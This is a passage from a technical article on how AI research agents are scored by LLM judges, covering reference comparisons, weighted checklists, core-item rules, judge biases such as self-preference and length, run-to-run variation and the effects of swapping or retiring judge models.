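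OpenAI also released an automated grader, and other researchers now run the open tasks with their own LLM judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026), a study of the energy that AI systems use, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the task, a rubric and the source material, and had it compare the two pieces of work. Two other judge models checked its consistency, and pairs of judges agreed 72% to 77% of the time. For a verdict with two equally common outcomes, 75% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.5.

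*Joules-to-GDP* counts a tie with the human as a success, which can change the result considerably. In the K-Bench pairs, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol 22% of the time but won or tied 61% of the time. An overall win rate can also hide large differences between tasks. In The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 has a win rate of 14% on plain-text tasks and 45% to 48% on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. The tasks differ as well as the formats, so these figures don't show whether appearance swayed the graders.

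*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) uses a reference report as the opponent, and combines the comparison with a checklist. For each of its 100 tasks, scoring has four steps:

1. The judge model decides how much weight to give comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. *FS-Researcher* (2026) adds that these weights are averages over several attempts.
2. Within each dimension, the judge writes criteria for the task and gives each one a weight.
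3. It scores both the agent's report and the reference report against every criterion.
4. A program combines the weighted scores into one total per report, S, and calculates

score = 100 × S(agent) / (S(agent) + S(reference))

A report with the same total as the reference scores 50, and one with twice the total scores 67. If the reference has a total of 8 out of 10, an agent that improves its total from 9 to 10 raises its relative score only from 52.9 to 55.6. The relative score is also a poor test of facts, because an error that both reports share lowers the agent's score little or not at all.

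The benchmark is still in use, but the judge has changed. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives results from September 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge and reference reports that Google's agent wrote in April 2025. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, as the original benchmark did. The 2025 and 2026 scores use the same formula but aren't directly comparable because the judges differ.

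Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, object that the method is somewhat circular because a language model writes both the criteria and the reference reports. The method's successor, Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, addresses much of this objection. It has 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria written by experts, about 71 per task. Each task comes from a published review article that the agent may not consult, and the agent gets credit for rediscovering the article's findings.

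### Order, length and self-preference

Some of the best-documented biases of LLM judges concern the order of the reports, their length, and whether the judge model wrote them.

Order matters only when a judge sees two reports together. Suppose a judge ignores the content in 20% of comparisons and picks whichever report comes first. An agent that deserves to win 70% of the time will win 76% if its report always comes first, and 56% if it always comes second. The usual correction is to randomise or balance the order. *FS-Researcher* reports that DeepConsult, a benchmark that compares reports with those of OpenAI's agent, randomises it, and *Joules-to-GDP* balances it. Balancing favours neither agent, but it gives a win rate of 66% in this example, which still understates the difference between them. A stricter correction is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts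 differ, which takes twice as many judgements.

Length is harder to correct for, because a longer report may deserve a higher score. Sharma and colleagues scored reports from three commercial agents against checklists and found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Google's and OpenAI's agents, and a weaker one for Perplexity's. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a checklist benchmark from Tencent, found a rank correlation of 0.60 between 12 agents' scores and the average length of their reports. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score and by far the longest reports, averaging 23,679 characters. But Hy4 Preview scored higher than Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro (49.7% against 43.1%) with shorter reports (9,959 characters against 12,089).

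Neither study isolates the bias. Sharma and colleagues point out that doing so would take an experiment that varies the length and keeps the information the same. For now, designers rely on instructions and narrow questions. Under the LifeSearch prompt, the judge must not be lenient because a report is long or well structured, or automatically fail one because it is short.

Self-preference is easier to measure. Two of the three judges in K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models tested. For each of these two, Brueckner and colleagues calculated how much higher the judge scored itself than the other models on average, then subtracted the same gap in the other two judges' scores. Sol gave itself 7.90 and the other models an average of 5.06, a gap of 2.84. The other two judges gave Sol 8.10 and the other models 6.09, a gap of 2.01. Sol's self-preference was therefore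 0.83 points, compared with 0.11 for Grok.

The effect was large enough to decide first place. Sol finished 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 in the combined results, but only because Sol, as a judge, gave Opus 6.40. The other two judges gave Opus 8.15 and 8.29 and put it narrowly ahead of Sol. Sol also ranked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second, while the other judges ranked it fourth.

These figures don't show whether Sol recognised its own writing or applied a different standard of quality that OpenAI's models happen to meet. Either way, neither hiding the models' names nor using judges from three companies solved the problem. Brueckner and colleagues recommend leaving the contestants off the panel, or adding enough neutral judges to outnumber them.

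### Checklists for free text

A checklist limits the judge's freedom without restricting the form of the report. This might help because, as *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains, a judge given only a broad criterion such as "depth" may read only part of the report, consider only some of what the criterion covers, or concentrate on superficial features. Judges will also differ in how they do this. *DEER* therefore applies the same 101 items to all 50 of its tasks, which makes scores comparable across tasks. A fixed list can't include the facts specific to each subject, so experts add guidance for each task on what a good report should include.

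Most checklist benchmarks write a new list for each task. LifeSearch has 203 tasks and 4,014 criteria, or about 20 per task, and the judge marks each criterion as passed or failed. The score for a task is

score = Σ wᵣyᵣ / Σ wᵣ

where wᵣ is the weight of criterion *r*, from 0 to 1, and yᵣ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The benchmark score is the plain average over tasks, so a task with 30 criteria counts no more than one with 10. Each criterion also has a label, "must have" or "nice to have". The judge sees the label, but the formula doesn't use it, and a report can fail a "must have" criterion and still score well.

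None of the LifeSearch weights is negative, so a report that includes something it shouldn't can lose only the credit for a criterion that forbids it. In one task, a research group wanted papers on winter wheat, and Hy4 Preview included one on spring wheat. It failed the criterion that every paper should concern winter wheat, but lost nothing else.

ResearchRubrics can subtract points as well as withhold them. Its 2,593 criteria have weights from −5 to +5, and the negative ones describe faults such as factual errors, irrelevant material or verbosity. The judge can also mark a criterion as partially satisfied, which counts as half. The score is

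score = Σ wᵣmᵣ / (sum of the positive weights)

where mᵣ is 1, 0.5 or 0. For a negative criterion, "satisfied" means that the report has the fault. In *DRACO*, about a tenth of the criteria are negative. Its scores stop at zero, but the ResearchRubrics formula has no such floor. Sharma and colleagues call criteria with weights of ±4 or ±5 mandatory, but here too a report that fails one loses only the points.

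LLM judges agreed less with human experts when criteria allowed partial credit. Agreement, measured as F1 averaged over the verdicts, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some drop was inevitable, since a third option creates more ways to disagree, but a drop this large suggests that graders interpret "partially satisfied" differently. Sharma and colleagues also found that adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by up to about four points, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by roughly 15 to 20 points.

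### One fatal error

In a weighted average, strong results on minor points can make up for a fatal error. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) prevents this. In each of its 52 tasks, an agent designs experiments, requests them from a simulated laboratory built on real records, and submits a report. Each task's rubric marks a few items as core, meaning the report is wrong without them. If any core item gets less than full credit, the whole run scores zero.

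Suppose agent C writes a report on the four battery makers. Its figures are all correct and it cites a filing for each one, but it recommends Birch for having the highest margin, even though its own table shows Birch has the lowest.

| Criterion | Weight | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 2025 revenue for all four firms to within 2% | 0.8 | met |
| Gives all four margins to within one point | 0.8 | met |
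| Gives the three published backlogs to within 2% | 0.6 | met |
| Notes that Dorn does not publish its backlog | 0.6 | met |
| Cites a company filing for every figure | 0.8 | met |
| Explains the trade-offs between the firms clearly | 0.4 | met |
| Recommends a firm for reasons that the figures support (core) | 1.0 | unmet |

C scores 4.0 out of 5.0, or 80%, under the LifeSearch formula. If the author adds a negative criterion with a weight of −1.0 for recommending a firm on a false basis, C scores 3.0 out of 5.0, or 60%, under the ResearchRubrics formula. C scores zero under the core-item rule.

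Suppose agent D recommends Birch for its large backlog, which the figures do support, but gets one revenue figure and one margin wrong and leaves several figures without a citation. It fails three criteria worth 0.8 each and scores 2.6 out of 5.0, or 52%, under all three methods. Averaging puts C ahead of D, with or without the penalty, but the core-item rule reverses the order. An investor who reads only the recommendation would probably prefer D, while an analyst who wants the table and will draw their own conclusion would prefer C.

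The core-item rule also makes each verdict on a core item matter much more. If the judge wrongly passes C's recommendation, C's score rises from 80% to 100% under averaging, but from zero to 100% under the core-item rule. Such errors are plausible, since Wang and colleagues tested 11 LLM-judge set-ups on 402 LifeSearch criteria and the best one matched the human verdicts 84% of the time.

Wan and Zhu require the judge to cite a passage in the report or a particular experiment for every item. They also use two further calls to the judge to check any core item that gets full credit, and the item scores zero if either check fails. The extra checks reject more wrong reports, but also more correct ones. Suppose each call wrongly rejects a correct item 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. A correct item then passes all three calls 86% of the time, and a correct report with three core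 items keeps credit for all of them only 63% of the time. The same model makes all the calls, though, so its errors probably overlap and the loss is smaller.

The published results suggest that the scoring works reasonably well. For 21 tasks with both correct and incorrect reports, Wan and Zhu sorted the reports by their conclusions without looking at the scores. In 19 of the tasks, every correct report outscored every incorrect one. But the rule contributes to low averages. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100, which includes zeros for runs that may have got much of the work right.

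### Facts and small judgements on the same list

The criteria on a checklist can differ greatly. LifeSearch illustrates its rules with two fictional subscription plans, and one criterion requires the report to give Plan A's price as 20 dollars a month on 30 June 2026. This is much like a cell, because it has a value, a unit and a date, and the judge only has to find the figure and compare it. About 40% of the LifeSearch criteria name a specific number, event or document. Experts check the facts beforehand and write them into the criteria, so the judge doesn't need to search the web.

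The battery checklist item "Explains the trade-offs between the firms clearly" requires a small holistic judgement. The judge has to decide which trade-offs matter, how clear the explanation is, and how clear it must be to pass. Two judges could agree about the quality of the passage and still give opposite verdicts because one has a higher standard. Their disagreement would show up as a 6 and a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, but on a checklist it becomes a pass and a fail.

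Many criteria fall in between. One LifeSearch criterion requires a report to explain how Plan A's lower price supports the recommendation, given a $25 budget. The judge must still assess an argument, but the criterion specifies which argument to look for. This leaves less to judge than a criterion such as "argues well", although a report that makes a different, better argument for the same plan might fail.

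A criterion can include a number without testing whether the report's figure is accurate. One LifeSearch task concerns the popularity of a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub as of 20 July 2026. One of its criteria requires the report to distinguish two measures of popularity, and gives 99,065 and about 813 as example values. DeepSeek-V4 Pro gave 103,146 and 838, which it had collected a month after the cutoff date. The judge passed the report on this criterion because it distinguished the measures. A separate criterion about the date caught the error. Cell-by-cell scoring would have checked each figure against its own reference value and tolerance.

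A criterion that combines several facts gives no partial credit, as with the margins in the first battery checklist. Another LifeSearch task concerns Dify, a tool for building AI applications. One criterion requires the report to name two ways of starting a workflow and to state that they can't be used together. Hy4 Preview named both but didn't mention the restriction, so it got no credit for that criterion. Wang and colleagues instruct their writers to test one requirement at a time, but they evidently missed this one.

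The K-Bench results suggest that including the correct fact in a checklist item matters at least as much as making the question narrow. On average, two judges' scores for the same run differed by 1.47 points for scientific accuracy but only 0.59 for communication. Brueckner and colleagues think this is because a judge of accuracy must form its own view of the science, whereas good communication is visible on the page. A judge has the same problem with a checklist item that reads only "the figures are accurate". If the item includes the correct figure, its author has already worked out what is correct.

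## Whether the same answer gets the same score again

A leaderboard usually gives each agent one score, without showing how much that score would change if someone graded the same reports again. The same judge might grade a report differently on a second run. The benchmark's makers might switch to a different judge model, or the company that hosts the model might update or retire it. The judge might also receive different input, such as a reworded prompt or only part of the report.

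Judge drift occurs when unchanged outputs get different scores because the judge model, its version, its prompt or its inputs changed. Random variation between runs of an unchanged judge is a separate problem and the easiest to measure.

### Running the same judge again

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote and graded projects based on an assignment for third-year statistics students. Each project consisted of code that obtained and analysed a dataset, and a short paper about the results. Every grader used the same 26-item rubric. Some breaches, such as using simulated instead of real data, reduced the whole score to zero.

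When one model graded the same final submission three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. The difference ranged from about 2 points for GPT-6 Sol to 5 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Only 12% of submissions got the same score all three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated its score most often, on a third of submissions, but mainly because it gave so many of them full marks.

Variation of this size matters most when comparing two versions of the same work. The writers revised their projects twice after reading the grader's comments. After the second revision, 51% of the score changes were smaller than the grader's variation between runs.

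Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar measurement for long research reports in *RubricAtlas*. They took the questions that analysts regularly address in 3,079 Chinese financial reports and divided them into 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints. One checkpoint might be whether a report compares an oil company with named competitors. The judge selects the passages relevant to a question, then uses them to mark each checkpoint.

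DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded 100 of the agents' reports twice, which gave an estimated standard deviation of 4.1 points per report. The second run also used shorter wording for some criteria, so not all of this variation is random. For an average over 98 tasks, the estimate falls to 0.42 points, close to the 0.41 (4.1 / √98) expected if the errors are independent.

Another of their results casts some doubt on whether the errors are independent. When the same judge regraded 30 unchanged reports, the average score fell by 2.5 points. With independent errors of 4.1 points per report, the averages of two runs would typically differ by about 4.1 × √2 / √30 = 1.1 points. The fall could still be chance, but it may mean that the judge can be slightly stricter throughout one run than in the run before.

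The usual remedy for random variation is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues tried this with six judge models on a fifth of their benchmark, and most of the improvement came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### How often judges are wrong

Researchers look for consistent mistakes by comparing a judge's verdicts with people's. For DeepWeb-Bench, Xie and colleagues had two people independently score 200 cells, balanced across question types and score levels. Cohen's kappa between the people's consensus and the GPT-5.5 judge was 0.82. It was above 0.90 for cells whose reference value was precise or "not available", and most disagreements involved ranges.

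Kappa isn't itself an error rate, but it can be used to estimate roughly how often the grader and the people disagreed. If the four possible marks were equally common in the sample, chance agreement would be 25% and observed agreement would be 0.25 + 0.82 × 0.75 = 86.5%, so they would have disagreed on about one cell in seven.

GPT-5.5 was also one of the nine agents it graded, and it finished first, 1.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. The human check does little to rule out self-preference, because it covered only 200 cells, or about 22 per agent. It's also unclear which direction any bias would run. In Alexander's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own final submissions 37 points higher than the other six graders did, but GPT-6 Sol scored its own 3 points lower and Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower. These gaps partly reflect how strict each model was overall, since models that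 gave themselves high scores tended to give everyone high scores. Regrading the DeepWeb-Bench answers with another company's model would test for self-preference more directly.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, has a lower measured error rate. It contains 200 professional tasks for agents that involve drawings, charts and scanned documents, with an average of 71 criteria per task. Each criterion states the expected value, tolerance or property, so marking it is much like scoring a cell. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, can run code and look at rendered pages.

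Three experts graded one output for each of 50 tasks. The judge disagreed with the majority of the experts on 3.8% of the criteria, wrongly passing 2.4% and wrongly failing 1.4%. The experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, which suggests that the criteria left very little to interpret. The sample overrepresented high-weight criteria, so the judge's error rate could differ on minor formatting points.

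If the judge's error rates are the same for good and bad work, its scores understate the difference between the two. The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those they passed. At these rates, an output that truly meets 30% of its criteria will score 0.30 × 0.979 + 0.70 × 0.071 = 34.3% on average, which is 4.3 points too high. One that meets 90% will average 88.8%, which is 1.2 points too low.

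The largest of these checks is RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues' test of LLM judges on coding and research reports. About a third of its 2,458 human-labelled judgements concern coding. For these, the judge reads a record of everything the agent did, which averages 49,400 tokens, about seven times the length of the research reports.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled judgements | 1,615 | 843 |
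| Best judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 |
| Its balanced accuracy | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators' average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

People also found the coding records harder, so length and complexity probably explain much of the difference. GPT-5.4, the best judge of the coding records, came only fifth on research reports. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 88.1% on the reports but 71.6% on the coding records.

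On research reports, most judges did better with criteria about format and numbers than with those about logic and facts. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format, 93.3% on numbers and 86.4% on logic. When Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found two common mistakes. Some judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, while others added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular wording.

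### From wrong cells to a wrong total

Whether such errors matter depends on how they combine. Suppose a judge gives the wrong mark to 10% of cells, each wrong by half a credit, and is equally likely to be too generous or too strict. The standard deviation of the error in one cell is

σ = √(0.10 × 0.5²) = 0.158

The score for a task is the mean of its *n* cells. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors in two cells, the standard deviation of the error in the mean is

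σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With 64 independent cells, as in a DeepWeb-Bench task, the error is 0.158 / 8 = 0.020, or 2 percentage points. With the 12 cells of the battery table, it would be 4.6 points. Scoring more cells therefore makes the total more stable, even if the judge is no better at scoring each one.

The benefit shrinks quickly when errors are related. With a correlation of only 0.05, the error in the 64-cell mean is

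0.158 × √((1 + 63 × 0.05) / 64) = 0.040

or 4 points, twice as much as before. Adding cells hardly helps after that, because the error can't fall below σ√ρ, which is 3.5 points here.

A judge could easily produce an average correlation of 0.05 between cells. The eight cells in a column of a DeepWeb-Bench table answer the same question about different companies, so a judge that misunderstands the question's scoring rule may make the same mistake in all eight. Each cell shares its column with seven of the other 63 cells. If the correlation is 0.45 within columns and zero between them, the average is 0.45 × 7 / 63 = 0.05.

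A constant difference in severity doesn't average out. If all the wrong marks are half a credit too low, the expected score falls by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 points, however many cells there are. The table shows the three cases for one task and for a benchmark of 100 tasks, assuming errors in different tasks are independent unless they all go the same way.

| Wrong marks (10% of cells, by half a credit) | One task of 64 cells | Mean of 100 tasks |
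|---|---|---|
| Either direction, independent | typically off by 2 points | typically off by 0.2 |
| Either direction, correlation of 0.05 | typically off by 4 points | typically off by 0.4 |
| Always too low | 5 points too low on average | 5 points too low |

A judge's severity doesn't change the ranking if it shifts every agent's score equally, so it matters less for a ranking than for an absolute score. Independent errors of 0.2 points per agent are unlikely to reverse the 1.5-point lead in DeepWeb-Bench. But if the judge were half a credit more lenient to one of the two agents on 3% of the cells, the gap between them would shift by 1.5 points, which could produce the whole lead.

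The same calculation for MKA, with 71 equally weighted criteria and independent errors on 3.8% of them, gives a typical error of √0.038 / √71, or 2.3 points per task. False passes outnumber false fails, which also raises the score by 1 point on average. A wrong verdict on a yes-or-no criterion changes the score by a full credit instead of half a credit, so the 3.8% error rate produces about as much noise as the 10% rate in the first example.

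### Replacing the judge

Two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree if they make different mistakes. The errors of three of the strongest judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on the individual model than on the difficulty of the criteria.

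Suppose two judges each get 8% of the criteria wrong, and both are wrong on 16.1% of the criteria that at least one gets wrong. They then share errors on about 2.2% of all criteria. Their verdicts differ where only one of them is wrong, so replacing one judge with the other would change about 8 + 8 − 2 × 2.2 = 11.6% of the verdicts, even though they are equally accurate. A panel of judges could outvote many of these errors, but it would work less well than a panel of independent judges, because two independent judges would share errors on only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the criteria.

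The judges also differed in strictness, and these differences varied with the type of material. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Opus sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini became more permissive, and Opus was strict about facts and formatting.

RubricAtlas tested how much the scores of research reports change with a different judge model. GPT-6-luna regraded all 989 reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had graded, and it also redid the selection of passages. The two judges agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 checkpoints, with a kappa of 0.71. GPT-6-luna answered yes on 48% of the checkpoints and DeepSeek on 56%, and GPT-6-luna's scores for whole reports were 8.0 points lower on average.

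The judges disagreed on 14.6% of checkpoints, and their rates of yes verdicts differed by 8 points. DeepSeek alone must therefore have given a yes verdict on about 11.3% of checkpoints, and GPT-6-luna alone on about 3.3%. More than three quarters of the disagreements went the same way, so they don't cancel out over a long checklist.

The ranking of the ten agents barely changed between the two judges. Wang and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Only three of the 45 pairs of agents changed order, all involving agents in the middle of the table whose scores were within about a point of each other. Both judges put Claude Opus 5.5 first and GLM-5.3 second, although neither lead was statistically secure. The judges ran with different reasoning settings, so the comparison is between two complete set-ups.

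The judges also responded similarly when a report's content changed. In each of 30 reports, the researchers deleted every passage that answered one particular question. On the 27 questions they analysed, the average mark for the affected question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under DeepSeek and from 0.57 to 0.19 under GPT-6-luna. Marks for questions that shared none of the deleted text changed by about 0.03, about as much as when the judges regraded unchanged reports.

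The judges' verdicts matched each other more often than either judge's matched a person's. The first author marked 300 checkpoints without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with DeepSeek on 74.3% and with GPT-6-luna on 71.7%. These percentages understate the usual agreement because the sample deliberately included extra checkpoints on which the judges had disagreed, but they are still a reason not to treat the 85.4% as accuracy.

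Judges can differ far more in severity than these two. In Alexander's study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol gave average marks of 55% and 57%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both gave 78%, on largely the same projects. For each writer's first submissions, the gap between the strictest and most lenient graders' average marks was 28 points on average. When one grader marked the same first submission three times, the gap between its highest and lowest scores averaged only 6 points. Only a small part of this difference arises because seven graders will cover a wider range than three runs.

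All seven graders had the same rubric but applied different standards, and the rule that reduces some projects to zero increased the disagreement. Haiku's first submissions averaged 2% when Opus graded them and 54% when Haiku did. Haiku also gave zero to four projects by other models that no other grader scored as zero.

Apart from Haiku, the graders mostly agreed on the order of the projects, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. But they could still miss serious faults. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, and only the use of simulated data changed the score substantially.

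### Criteria that a judge can observe

Judges can agree more closely when the criteria are more specific. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) studied agents that turn interface designs into working web pages. Three LLM judges used two rubrics to score how the agents worked in the same 92 runs. A language model wrote the first rubric, which had eight parts. Experienced engineers wrote the second, which had four parts and referred to events that a judge could find in the record of the run, such as the agent creating a file of colours and fonts before it built the page.

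Average weighted kappa between pairs of judges, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, rose from 0.46 with the first rubric to 0.60 with the second. Almost all of the improvement involved Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.65 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.31 to 0.52 with GPT-5.2. Agreement between Claude and GPT-5.2 hardly changed (0.63 to 0.64). The rubrics differed in who wrote them, how many parts they had and how observable their criteria were, so the experiment doesn't show which difference raised agreement.

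Despite the better agreement, the scores were still not a good guide to individual runs. Gupta and Chandwani compared the LLM judges with a human expert who chose between pairs of finished pages. On individual runs, kappa with the expert was only 0.06 for the scores of working methods and 0.08 for the scores of finished pages. The expert and the LLM judges did agree in ranking two agents above the third overall. The low kappa for working methods could partly reflect good pages produced by poor methods, but that can't explain the low kappa for finished pages.

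In RubricAtlas, the same two judges also checked the same reports against ten general rules about flaws in facts, evidence and reasoning. Median kappa was 0.16 for these rules and 0.71 for the specific checkpoints. On the rule about whether a report respects its sources' qualifications, DeepSeek flagged 341 questions and GPT-6-luna flagged 25, with only eight in common. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules left judges to set thresholds, such as what counts as "overstated". The two tests also differed in how common positive verdicts were and how much reasoning DeepSeek did, so specificity may not explain the whole gap in kappa.

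### When a company retires the judge

Most benchmark makers use a judge that another company hosts, and they can't keep it running after the company withdraws it. *DeepResearch Bench*, the benchmark that compares each report with a reference report, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge, for example. On 24 April 2026, it announced that Google would deprecate the model on 17 June and that the benchmark's makers would test possible replacements against human judgements.

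They published the results on 11 May. GPT-5.5 scored 71.82 overall for agreement with people, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 70.58 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 70.11. Agreement between the human annotators was 68.78. GPT-5.5 became the new judge, but the choice was fairly close, and each model came first on at least one of the four component measures.

*DeepResearch Bench* didn't try to convert the old scores into new ones. It accepted results from either judge until the end of May and displayed them on separate leaderboards, so that each ranking used only one judge. This keeps each ranking consistent, but an agent that appears only on the old leaderboard can't be compared with one that appears only on the new leaderboard unless someone regrades its reports.

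Regrading the same reports can change some scores more than others. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared their own research agent with commercial systems on this benchmark. They regraded the commercial systems' existing reports so that the same version of the judge scored every system. The table compares three of their new scores with those *DeepResearch Bench* originally published.

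| System | Original score | After regrading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.67 | 41.56 | +0.89 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.22 | 40.74 | +0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.48 | 34.32 | +5.84 |

The order stayed the same, but the gap between the two Claude models shrank from 12.2 points to 7.2, so no constant correction would turn the old scores into the new ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score for depth of insight rose by 9.6 points and the score for readability by only 1.3. The changes reflect the new version, ordinary variation between runs, and any other differences in the procedure. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain a change of nearly six points in an average over 100 tasks.

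The original judge for *DRACO*, Perplexity's checklist benchmark, was Gemini 3 Pro, which is also no longer available. According to Steel.dev, which publishes a *DRACO* leaderboard, Anthropic found that changing the judge moves scores by 10 to 25 points but preserves the order of the systems. The leaderboard includes results from three judges, so one system could appear well ahead of another only because its judge was more lenient, even if either judge alone would have put the two in the right order.

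The best way to keep scores comparable is to save the original reports and regrade all of them whenever the judge changes. Reporting the judge's exact version with every score helps readers avoid false comparisons, but the grading can't be rerun with that judge once the model is retired. Benchmarks that compare answers using only code avoid this problem, as long as someone preserves the code.

### Changing what the judge sees

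A judge's accuracy can also change when the model stays the same but the prompt changes. Peng and colleagues tested two alternative prompts, one that told the judge to accept equivalent wording and a strict one that required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely. On research reports, the six judges' balanced accuracy changed by between −4.0 and +2.4 points. On coding records, the strict prompt lowered Kimi K2.6's accuracy by 9.2 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8. A prompt that improves one judge may therefore make its replacement less accurate.

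Asking about several criteria in one call saves money because the judge reads the output only once. On research reports, this had small and mixed effects on accuracy. On coding records, every model lost accuracy, often more than ten points, when it judged four or five criteria together. Starting to batch criteria to cut costs may therefore change a benchmark's scores even if the judge, the rubric and the reports stay the same.

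The form of the output also matters. Singh and colleagues point out that extracting a file's text leaves out its charts and formatting, while an image of a spreadsheet hides its formulas and can cut off wide sheets, so their judge gets the files themselves. In Alexander's study, 51 gradings ended without a score because the submission was too large for the grader to read.

Changing the rubric can alter the agents' ranking more than changing the judge does. Wang and colleagues recalculated the RubricAtlas scores using, for each task, only the questions that appeared in one expert report, the one that had supplied the task's topic. The agents' reports and the judge's verdicts stayed the same. Average scores rose by 10.5 points, and tau with the original ranking was 0.60, or about nine reversed pairs out of 45, compared with three after the judge swap. Some of the change in ranking came from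 having fewer questions, because random selections of the same size gave a tau of 0.81. The rest depended on which questions the expert report covered.

### How repeatable are overall scores?

Few studies measure as directly how much overall scores for long research reports vary on regrading. The repeated runs in RubricAtlas used checkpoints, and those in Alexander's study used a rubric of 26 items, so neither shows how much a single score from 0 to 10 would change if the same judge graded the same report again. The *DeepResearch Bench* scores that changed on regrading were also totals from weighted criteria.

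K-Bench provides the closest holistic comparison for a change of judge, because its three judges scored each result as a whole. Their average overall scores differed by up to 10 points out of 100, but the ranking barely changed. In RubricAtlas, where the judges marked thousands of small checkpoints, scores shifted by 8 points and the ranking also stayed nearly the same. The tasks and judges were different, so the similarity doesn't show that the two methods are equally reliable.

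Random errors in overall scores also average out over many tasks. If a judge's score for a report typically varies by one step on a scale from 0 to 10, a single result is uncertain by about 10 points out of 100. The mean of 100 such results is uncertain by only about 1 point, if the errors are independent. Cell-by-cell scoring therefore has its clearest advantage when only one report is scored, because it averages over many cells while holistic scoring gives a single score.

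## Which method better recognises good work: direct comparisons

A scoring method can be repeatable and still rank reports in the wrong order. To find out which method ranks them better, researchers must already know the right order, but each method implies its own definition of quality. The better report is the one that meets more criteria under a checklist, or the one that judges prefer under comparative judgement.

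The definitions can give different rankings even when the same people apply both. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which three experts assessed language models' replies twice, giving each reply an overall score from 1 to 5 and answering yes-or-no questions about whether it followed its instructions. Kendall's tau between the overall scores and the shares of yes answers was only 0.53, but this doesn't show which ranking is right.

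Researchers therefore need an outside standard. Some deliberately produce better and worse versions of the same work, then test whether each method ranks them in the intended order. Others use expert grades or ask people which report they prefer overall. The first approach depends on the researchers' own idea of quality. In the second, people usually judge the work using one of the methods being compared, so an LLM judge that gives one overall score may have an advantage when the standard is also one overall score. Real-world outcomes would be more independent, but they can be poor evidence of quality. In law, for example, a strong brief can lose because the facts favour the other side.

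### Lawyers who used both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics with comparative judgement on answers written at different intended quality levels. The 30 tasks come from the legal AI company Harvey and include drafting counterarguments to a court brief and preparing a checklist for closing a share purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was prompted to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

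Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience graded the answers. For each task, a lawyer saw three answers, one at each level, and either scored them with a rubric legal experts had written for that task or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, or about 17 scores per level and 17 preferences per pair of levels in each task.

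| | Comparative judgement | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-quality answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" after pooling | 97% | 57% |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" after pooling | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" after pooling | 83% | 53% |

Comparative judgement did better on every measure, but the gap was very large for rank correlation and modest for the win rate. The gaps differ because the win rate counts each judgement separately, with a tied rubric score as half a win, whereas for the rank correlation Yang and colleagues first combined all the lawyers' judgements on a task. They averaged the rubric scores and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences.

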